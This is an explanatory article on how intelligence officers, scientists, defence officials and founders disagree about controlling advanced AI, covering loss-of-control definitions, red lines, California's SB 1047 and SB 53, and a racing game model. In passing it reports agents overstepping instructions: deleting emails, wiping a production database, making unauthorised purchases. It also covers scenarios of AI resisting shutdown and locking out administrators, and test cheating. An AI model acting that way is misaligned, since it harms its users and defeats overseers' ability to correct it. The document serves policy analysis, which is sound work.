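# How spies, scientists, defence officials and founders disagree about keeping advanced AI under control

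## What keeping AI under control means, and who disagrees about it

In September 2023 a computer scientist, a NATO official, a former head of MI6 (Britain's foreign intelligence service) and several company founders spoke at CogX, a technology festival in London, about how to keep advanced AI under control. Their answers conflicted, as Taylor reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (2023).

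Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means today's most capable general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write, program and answer questions on nearly any subject. Developers train these models on vast amounts of data, adjusting billions of numerical parameters, or weights, until the outputs improve, rather than writing the models' behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, points out that developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour.

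Companies now also sell models as agents, which can send emails, run code and buy things on their own. A person can catch a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent has already taken the wrong step by the time anyone reads about it.

### Three meanings of control

An engineer who talks about control usually means that a system does what its developer intends, which the field calls alignment. This is hard to achieve because training rewards behaviour, and quite different aims can produce the same behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location instead of fetching the coin, and during training both aims led to the same behaviour.

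Control can also mean that people are able to stop or correct a system, whatever it is doing. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for superintelligence at Meta, set an agent called OpenClaw to work on her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. On the real one the agent began deleting emails, and Yue could not stop it from her phone. She had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post that Ahmed quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026). The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

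Ministers and generals often use "control" to mean that a state or a company decides who may use a system, and for what. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, "undressed" pictures of women and girls for users who asked it to. The dispute was over whether anyone should be able to order this, rather than whether Grok obeyed its users. Ahmed credits the threat of government action with a change of approach.

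This last kind of control is weakest over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall a copy or switch it off, and whoever has it can remove the safeguards fairly easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. If that is right, a restriction on who may use a new ability is effective for about that long, unless something also restrains the publishers of weights.

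In practice, an AI system can be under control in one of these three senses but not in another. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, observe that a system which reliably pursues its developer's aims may refuse its user, in which case the developer's control limits the user's. They also note that safety measures might restrain a badly aligned system, though researchers dispute whether they would be enough for a very capable one. A perfectly obedient model with a working off switch will still obey whoever holds it, including a thief.

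*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises most writers who warn of losing control of AI for never defining control. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, for instance when AI disrupts a food supply they depended on. The definition is very broad and does not by itself identify what is new about AI; the paper acknowledges that such losses "have existed for a long time". Its more useful point for the CogX dispute is that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a defence ministry that wins control over how soldiers use a model may be taking it from the company that built the model.

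### Degrees of losing it

Official definitions of "loss of control" differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A model that cheats on a test arguably already meets the European definition but falls far short of the stricter one.

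Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues tried to resolve this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published in November 2025 for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour. They searched 130 works for scenarios, found 40 that could fit at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then assessed how much harm each scenario would do and how hard it would be to interrupt, which gave them three degrees of loss of control.

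- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after receiving an instruction to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought goods without asking, when its user had only told it to find the cheapest option. Yue's inbox belongs here too.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and at great cost. In a scenario from the research institute RAND, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People do pull the systems offline in the end, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
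- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects everyone. The extinction of humanity is the standard example.

Stix and colleagues separate deviation from bounded and strict loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They took this threshold from a 2011 American risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event from $1 billion upwards, and adjusted it for inflation. They classed eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded, four as strict and none as deviation, and infer that writers do not really mean deviation when they speak of losing control.

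That inference is shakier than the categories. A search through works on the dangers of future AI will mostly turn up large dangers. The graph behind the scheme also uses one estimate, economic damage, for both how bad a scenario is and how hard it is to stop, so it cannot show a disaster that is terrible but brief. The vocabulary still helps show that a founder who calls today's failures manageable and a scientist who fears an unrecoverable one may not be contradicting each other. Stix and colleagues allow that some small failures could be early warnings of large ones, and that control may be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened.

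Bengio and colleagues call one form of that gradual slide *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own oversight stops meaning much. In *active* loss of control, a system undermines oversight, either because its aims have gone wrong or because somebody built or told it to. The Apollo scale leaves out the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain to quantify.

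Fears of the strict degree usually rest on two further ideas. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and it could presumably foresee and defeat attempts to switch it off. Recursive self-improvement is a quick way to get there, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the danger as abilities compounding faster than people can supervise them, and says a reassuring test result cannot show that the whole process is safe. Part of this is already happening. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their companies, which makes it harder for human staff to verify the oversight.

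### Who is arguing

The four groups at CogX had different jobs, and the jobs go some way towards explaining the answers.

**Intelligence officers** have to warn their governments about what other states and hostile groups can do, and they see secret information about rivals that nobody else in the debate has. Some security specialists already treat loss of control in the same way. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows the intelligence term "indications and warning", which means watching for early signs of an attack. According to Chin and colleagues, the signs it lists include scheming, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. But these signs appear inside AI systems, and a spy service has no ready way to see them unless a company gives it access. Intelligence agencies also gain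 money and standing when their governments start to treat a technology as a national security matter.

**Defence officials** are responsible for whether armed forces can fight and deter attacks. David van Weel was NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges when he spoke at CogX. Officials like him know what commanders want from AI and how it performs in military use. They stand to gain a stronger force from AI, and to lose badly if an adversary gets one first. They also buy AI systems, so they want those systems to obey them.

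**Scientists** are supposed to find out what is true, even if the answer is unwelcome. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist at CogX, had told the US Senate two months earlier that his last decade of research concerned "the problem of control", meaning how humans could permanently keep power over entities more powerful than themselves (Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). University researchers can speak freely but mostly study what companies release, while company researchers see unreleased models but may be less free to discuss them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, left Google to talk openly about the risks. Scientists also stand to gain grants, attention, a reputation for having been right early and, if they work at companies, a share of the profits.

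**Founders** answer to investors and customers. Those who run the leading laboratories see more than anyone else, because the internal tests and incidents are theirs, but they also have the most money at stake in moving fast. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* cites Bengio and colleagues' finding that companies' economic incentives hinder transparency, so the people who know the most have reasons not to share it. Founders of small companies have different concerns. Roeland Decorte, whose start-up extracts health data from sound, feared in 2023 that nobody would consult people like him about the rules. A testing requirement that a large laboratory can easily afford might put a ten-person company out of business, and such a company may depend on the open-weight models that worry a security official.

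People who benefit from a conclusion can still be right, and their interests do not always predict what they say. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such a warning about their own product seems to go against their commercial interests, though a cynic might say that it advertises the product's power and invites rules that smaller rivals cannot meet.

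Many people also belong to two groups. Yoshua Bengio is a professor, leads a research organisation called LawZero and chairs a report that governments commissioned. The Singapore document had more than 100 contributors, all acting in a personal capacity, including academics, officials from government safety institutes and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Summer Yue of Meta is also listed as a contributor.

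### Three questions, three doctrines

Three questions underlie the professional differences: whether people can control advanced AI at all, whether competition between companies and states prevents them from doing so even if they can, and who should set the rules. The answers are partly independent, since someone may think the technical problem is solvable and still expect rivals to skip the solution. Bengio and colleagues see pressure on companies to cut safeguards that take time or money. Casper and Mindermann reply that research on managing risks is often in competitors' interest too, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property.

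*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), sorts opinions by what people predict rather than by their profession. It distinguishes doctrines of dominance, extinction and replacement. Its writers include Alex Amadori and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a London group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and Eva Behrens and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI company.

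According to the *dominance doctrine*, superintelligence is possible, perhaps within years, and whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. On this view, once AI does most AI research, a small lead keeps growing and rivals cannot catch up. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences until it can disable any opponent with little harm to itself. This assumes that the builders can keep control of the system.

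Adherents of the *extinction doctrine* accept roughly the same forecast of progress but reject that assumption. They expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone has solved alignment. They think most goals such a system might pursue would require energy and materials that people need to live, and that nobody could take back control afterwards.

Supporters of the *replacement doctrine* expect AI to take over some or most of the work that people now do, with results that could be very good or very bad. They reject the forecast of upheaval and expect states and economies to continue in recognisable form.

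The dominance and extinction camps disagree about whether alignment will come in time, and both disagree with the replacement camp about how far the technology will go. Separating these disputes is useful because evidence about one may not help settle the other. It also explains some policy disagreements. A government that expects the first superintelligence to decide everything may threaten a rival's laboratories, while a government that expects an ordinary race for prosperity will see that threat as a reckless provocation.

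The scheme fits individuals less well, as its authors admit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appears under all three headings, for his argument that democracies must stay ahead, his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe (which includes deliberate misuse), and an essay about AI curing diseases within a familiar world order. People also change their minds. Dan Hendrycks, who helped to draft a Californian AI safety bill, put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent in 2021 and at 80 per cent in 2023. These estimates come from a list on Wikipedia and were responses to differently worded questions, so they show little beyond how far apart people are. The replacement camp is a catch-all that includes both optimistic investors and people who expect mass unemployment, and authors from outside the campaign against superintelligence might well have split it.

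The doctrines also don't divide neatly by profession. Alex Younger, the former head of MI6, worried at CogX about economic weakness and dependence on Chinese goods, which is closer to the replacement view than to the dominance view one might expect from a former spy chief. Even solving alignment would leave open the question of who gives the orders. Amadori and colleagues point out that a state that wins the race with a fully obedient superintelligence could still fall to a sudden coup, because whoever commands the system, by right or through a hidden backdoor, would no longer need anyone else's consent.

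## 2023 and 2024: the pause letter, the CogX debate and the first bills

By the time the speakers met at CogX, the public argument about halting AI development was six months old. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the important developers, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories could keep improving their existing systems, and the institute hoped they would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit.

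OpenAI had written that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems, and the institute replied that this point had come. It cited human cloning and changes to genes that children inherit as evidence that societies can halt a technology. But it never said how to measure whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4", or what should happen if the protocols were unfinished after six months.

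Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also lists Stuart Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who both spoke at CogX later that year. The count eventually passed 31,000, but no leading laboratory paused. The count is also a rough measure of agreement. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged within days that some people had maliciously added false names after the letter leaked, and that some real signatories did not agree with all of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wrote in TIME that he refused to sign because the letter was "asking for too little to solve it".

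The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but does not call for any particular measure. A chief executive could therefore sign it without changing any plans, whereas following the pause letter would have stopped the company's main project. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and professors from Chinese universities among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The centre, a San Francisco non-profit, confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so this list is more reliable than the pause letter's. It shows that fear of extinction was common among the people who built the technology, but not how likely they thought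 extinction was or what they would give up to prevent it.

### Who gains from talk of doomsday

Other people in the field thought the warnings did harm. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes two of them. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had forced out as a leader of its AI ethics team, accused Hinton of "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of women to worry about more distant dangers. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind ChatGPT, called the fears "detached from the reality" of what models could do and thought they got in the way of practical policy.

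In June 2023 the journal *Nature* took up this complaint in an editorial. The editors argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to own it, and that this helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. They also objected that a narrow group of executives and engineers was deciding which risks counted. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies AI's social effects, told the journal that industry letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

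Critics also suspected that large companies wanted regulation for their own benefit. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested that the American government license companies to train powerful models. An article in The Conversation argued that such licences would protect Google, OpenAI and Microsoft from small competitors, and quoted Mostaque's remark that they "are a kinda moat". This danger is called regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

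In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, a former and a current director of research centres at Cambridge, replied to *Nature*'s editorial. They argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price and Connelly offered this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept for the human species. They said *Nature*'s editors could not possibly know that the risk from AI is within this limit, though they did not claim that it exceeds it.

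That is a good answer to anyone who says the risk is too speculative to discuss. It is a weaker answer to the worry about competition, because if alarm makes governments race, raising the alarm also does harm, which Price and Connelly don't count. *Nature*'s mechanism is plausible. A minister who hears that superintelligence could overpower everyone might well conclude that their own country should get it first, and this argument for racing became much more prominent in 2024 and 2025. Later events gave less support to the editors' claim that talk of doomsday weakens the case for regulation. In 2024 fear of catastrophe produced a Californian bill with real penalties, which applied only to the largest developers, and the technology industry lobbied hard to stop it.

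### The positions at CogX

Speaking on 12 September 2023, Russell blamed the technology industry for telling governments for decades that regulation stifles innovation. He wanted governments across the world to agree on red lines, behaviours that AI systems must never engage in, such as copying themselves or hacking into someone else's computer. Regulators would take any system that crossed a red line off the market at once and fine its developer 10 per cent of annual revenue. According to Taylor, Russell said this "puts the existential risk on the company".

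Russell had explained the reasoning behind this to the US Senate in July. He told the senators that nobody knows how to write a safety test that would exclude exactly those systems that threaten humanity, but that it is possible to list some things no acceptable system does. Passing a test based on such a list would not prove a system safe, he said, and the main effect of the rules would be to force developers to do the research that makes systems predictable. He also wanted governments to license AI providers, and providers to be able to terminate a system and every copy of it. He answered the objection that this was burdensome by pointing out that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, and that around 50,000 new restaurants still open each year. He mentioned fines only as a possibility and gave no figure.

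Harari agreed with Russell about the danger and proposed a tax on large investments in AI, to pay for regulation and for institutions that could keep the technology under control. The money would help regulators compete for staff with AI companies, which pay well. Taylor gives no rate for the tax.

David van Weel of NATO also wanted regulation quickly. But he warned that rules based on what AI could do in 2023 would be obsolete in two years and would probably inhibit innovation. He asked for officials who understand what is coming and can change the rules as AI develops.

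Alex Younger, the former head of MI6, made the same observation about slow laws but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He applauded the ethical concern but said that if it made innovation too difficult, Britain would come to depend on China for basic goods and services. Europe had been tougher on the technology sector and had no global-scale technology companies, and Younger was "afraid there is a link". He may be right that heavy rules slow companies down, but Europe's record is weak evidence about AI rules in particular. The European Union's AI Act was still a draft at the time, so it cannot explain why earlier companies failed to grow.

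Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called the pause letter "foolish" and "anti-humanist" and said that AI development should, if anything, go faster. Founders were also divided, since Mostaque and Leahy had signed the letter.

Roeland Decorte, the health-data founder, told Taylor that anyone who really believes AI threatens humanity should invest in explainable AI, meaning systems whose reasoning people can inspect. He argued that regulators will never have the expertise to know what is inside an individual algorithm. He also thought they should talk to start-ups, because it is "too late" once a large corporation has spread a technology to the public. Like Kak, he objected to who gets consulted, though the two would probably have wanted different people included.

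The headline of Taylor's article also includes the quote "We're running at full speed toward a cliff", but Taylor does not name the speaker.

### Does law about AI go out of date?

Van Weel and Younger both said that law cannot keep up, and the European Union's AI Act was already evidence of this. Russell told the Senate that the EU had to add a section on language models during the drafting because nobody had them in mind at the start. Some member states wanted to rewrite the Act's definition of AI. The pause letter would also have become outdated as a law, because a permanent ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would by now cover models that anyone can download for free.

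In each of these examples, the rule describes the technology. A ban on behaviour describes an act and its victim, which change much more slowly. Breaking into a hospital's computers does the same harm whether a person, a 2023 chatbot or a 2026 agent does it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which Russell wrote with eight others, includes durability in its definition of a good red line, which applies consistently "across contexts, geographies and times", is clear enough to measure, and forbids something that nearly everyone already finds unacceptable.

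Russell and his co-authors admit that some of their candidates fail these tests. Whether an answer counts as advice on building a weapon of mass destruction depends on what the user already knows and intends. Defamation and discrimination mean different things in different countries. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site, discusses a harder case, a ban on AI systems seeking power. An assistant that asks for more computing time to finish a report has in some sense sought power. The post recommends first defining what is clearly allowed and clearly forbidden, then narrowing the grey area case by case. It describes self-replication as easier, because an inspector can observe copying.

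Even bans on self-replication and hacking could block legitimate uses. A company may want its agent to start twenty copies of itself to share a large job, and a bank may hire a security firm whose AI breaks into the bank's own network to find weaknesses. Speaking to China Daily in January 2025, Russell worded the replication rule as a ban on systems that replicate "without permission". That wording allows legitimate copying, but it makes the rule depend on who can give permission, and for what. If a developer can authorise copying in advance in its terms of service, the ban forbids very little.

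The complaint that law moves too slowly is right for definitions, size limits and testing methods, but mostly wrong for the prohibitions themselves. Governments can combine a stable ban with technical rules that change often. Russell's remedy for the technical rules was close to van Weel's. He wanted a new rule-making agency because he did not think Congress could keep up by passing bills. Younger's fear about the economy does not depend on laws being out of date, since an up-to-date rule can still be expensive.

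### When would the fine deter?

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, Russell's fine would be $2 billion. If regulators detect one violation in four, the expected fine is $500 million, and a company that cares only about expected profit will commit any violation that gains it more than that. If the gain is $1 billion, the chance of detection has to reach 50 per cent before the fine deters the company. If the gain is more than $2 billion, the fine is too small even if regulators catch every violation.

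This makes the violation sound like a decision, such as a factory's choice to dump waste, but a developer usually chooses how much to spend on making it less likely that its system will hack somebody. If a safety programme cut the chance of a violation from 30 to 10 per cent, it would save the company 20 per cent of the $500 million expected fine. The programme would therefore be worth at most $100 million to a company that worries only about the fine, which is a useful sum but far less than $2 billion.

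Removal from the market could easily matter more. If the withdrawn model would have earned another $6 billion in profit, getting caught costs $8 billion in total, the expected penalty rises to $2 billion, and the same safety programme is worth $400 million. All of these figures except the 10 per cent are invented, but they show that Russell's two penalties work best together and that a better chance of detection raises the value of both.

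The scheme is weakest against developers with little revenue. A start-up with sales of $5 million would be fined only $500,000, however dangerous its system was, although losing its only product might well put it out of business. Removal from the market does little against open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall them. Violations are also hard to detect, because the company usually learns of them first. A larger fine gives it more reason to keep quiet, unless the law also punishes concealment.

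*AI governance through global red lines* says that fines "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". This is slightly too strong, since a company that fears a fine for small violations may take precautions that also prevent large ones. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the worst disasters would cost far more than that.

For this reason the World Economic Forum article says that penalties after the event may not be enough where the stakes are high. It suggests that developers present a safety case before release, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use. This would make the proposal much stricter. The OECD-hosted post says that the makers of language models probably could not show that their systems will not cross a red line, because nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough and users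 keep finding new prompts that get round the safeguards. So if regulators insisted on proof, they would have to keep today's chatbots off the market until someone built a different kind of AI. Russell had accepted this in July 2023, when he told the Senate that providers must show that their systems meet the criteria, and "if that's not possible, so be it".

Younger's objection is much stronger against this version. A country could fine its companies for hacking by their AI systems without falling far behind China, but it might fall behind quickly if it banned every language model and China did not. Decorte's proposal also looks better here. An inspector can see that a system has copied itself without knowing why it did, but showing in advance that it never will requires understanding the system better than anyone did in 2023. Explainable AI would then be needed to enforce the strict rule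 and could hardly replace it.

### Voluntary commitments and summits

Governments first obtained promises from companies. On 21 July 2023 major AI companies accepted a set of safety commitments that the Biden administration had brokered. Taylor names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta among them. Google had itself written that self-regulation "is not enough". The commitments list several kinds of unacceptable behaviour by AI systems, but the companies promised only to "give significant attention" to them, as Russell pointed out to the Senate five days later. A critic in Scientific American called the commitments "toothless". They were voluntary, so a company that ignored them risked little more than damage to its reputation.

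In November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to an article by Russell, quoted in the blog post *Red Lines* (2025), 28 countries signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and affirmed the need to develop AI safely. The quoted passages of the declaration do not prohibit anything.

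At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify thresholds of risk that frontier systems must not cross without effective safeguards, and 20 technology organisations signed voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These thresholds are weaker than Russell's red lines. A company can still release a model that is able to help with biological weapons if it judges the safeguards good enough, whereas a red line would forbid the model from giving that help and require its withdrawal if it did. Thresholds suit abilities that also have legitimate uses, such as the knowledge of biology needed to make vaccines, but their strictness depends heavily on who decides which safeguards are effective.

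Binding prohibitions existed by 2025, but most of them restricted what people may do with AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans social scoring by public bodies and manipulation that people cannot consciously notice. Russell had asked for rules that forbid an AI system to do something regardless of what its user wants, and very few laws did that.

In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, backed by more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Harari supported it, arguing that people usually learn from their mistakes with a new technology but may not get the chance with AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a closed meeting that followed, more than two years after CogX. There, 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of frontier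 AI companies and government safety institutes, were still trying to identify which risks are unacceptable. In February 2026 Russell told a conference in Paris that AI systems' behaviour and test results were giving off "flashing warning signals" (The Star, *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*, 2026).

### SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed

The first serious American attempt to replace voluntary promises with legal duties came from California, where many of the leading laboratories have offices. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million in computing to train. It also covered versions of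 those models that someone had trained further for more than $10 million. Ordinary start-ups like Decorte's were well below both limits.

Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and build a way to shut everything down promptly. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required annual outside audits from 2026 and a report to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident, and it protected employees who reported safety concerns.

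The bill's shutdown duty was narrower than the one Russell had proposed to the Senate, which would have covered every copy of a system. The bill covered only copies "controlled by a developer", so a company could publish a model's weights without having to switch off copies on other people's machines. Developers also had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which is a sensible precaution if hospitals or power grids rely on the model.

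The penalties were also smaller than Russell's. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing cost $500 million, the maximum penalty would be $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, compared with $2 billion under Russell's rule for the company with $20 billion in revenue. A court could also award damages and order a company to stop.

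SB 1047 had support from inside and outside the industry. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of dangers up to human extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole bill for his *Guide to SB 1047*, called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed it on 28 August, according to the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Opponents thought it would crush innovation, and *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes the technology industry's intense lobbying campaign to defeat it. Without a federal law, the bill would have set a national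 standard in practice.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of by the risk they posed. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a "false sense of security". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also reported his complaint that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

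Newsom had a point about size. The bill required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year to keep the law current, but the $100 million minimum could change only with inflation. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model for $50 million, the agency could not have brought it under the law. The rest of the objection is weaker. The bill used size to decide who had to test for danger, and the test results to decide whether a model could go on sale. A regulator needs a shortcut like this because nobody can measure the risk of a model that does not exist yet, whereas its developer knows the budget in advance. If small models are dangerous as well, that is a better reason to extend the law to them than to exempt the large ones.

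Newsom seemed to prefer regulating how AI is used. Mowshowitz replied that if developers may build unsafe systems freely, the state cannot enforce limits on what users do with them, let alone on what the systems themselves do. His argument is most convincing for open-weight models and for agents that act on their own, and less so for hospitals and banks, which regulators already inspect. Newsom accepted that California might have to act without Congress, but said that any such law must rest on "empirical evidence and science", according to Legal Dive. Wiener answered that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

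### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener returned in 2025 with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Like SB 1047, it focuses on the most expensive models and on catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn about dangers. It drops SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and its annual outside audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 included audits but delayed them until 2030, because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee thought the young auditing industry needed time to grow.

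Late amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors, according to the committee's analysis. Developers now have to report some kinds of incident only if they cause harm, which makes the reports less useful as early warnings. Developers also no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they use only inside the company. Instead, they send summaries to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential. A company's most capable models are often unreleased, and outsiders have few other ways to learn about them.

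Anthropic supported SB 53, along with a coalition of civil society groups, labour organisations and AI safety groups. A large developer might support the law because a company that already writes safety protocols has little more to do than publish and follow them, while rivals that have none must start writing them. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty is 0.005 per cent of a year's sales, one two-thousandth of the fine that Russell proposed at CogX. A fine that small will hardly deter anyone by itself, so the law depends mostly on publicity from journalists, researchers and employees who compare what a company does with what it has published.

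## 2024 and 2025: the argument that rivals leave no choice but to race

While Californians argued over what a developer should do before releasing a model, people in Washington were asking whether America could risk slowing its developers down at all. Alex Younger had warned at CogX that too much caution would leave Britain dependent on China. A more drastic argument spread in 2024 and 2025: if the first superintelligence determines who holds power in the world, anyone who slows down for safety hands that power to someone less careful. Even people who fear extinction can accept this, because they can believe it without being reckless or doubting the danger.

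### Why careful competitors cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already expressed the argument as a mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability usually decides the race, and taking fewer precautions helps a team little.

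A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. AI researchers were roughly in this position in 2013. They knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard the problem was. Armstrong and colleagues look for the safety level at which no team gains by changing its own level while the others keep theirs, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. To find it, imagine one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

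- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to the team on average and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, se. The team gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs the team ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when a further cut would lose them as much as it gains them, which happens at s = μ/(ne). Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and cap s at 1, which represents complete safety.

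With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both had chosen 0.6, either could cut its safety by 0.01, gaining 0.006 and losing 0.005. At 0.4, the same cut would gain 0.004 and still lose 0.005, so neither team goes that low. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from the extra risk in its own AI, but a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning as much as before.

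All the teams end up worse off than if they had been careful. Two completely careful teams would each have an even chance of winning safely, for an average payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium they get 0.25 each, because half of the wins end in disaster. Neither team can fix this alone, because a completely careful team would still gain twice as much as it lost from a first small cut in safety.

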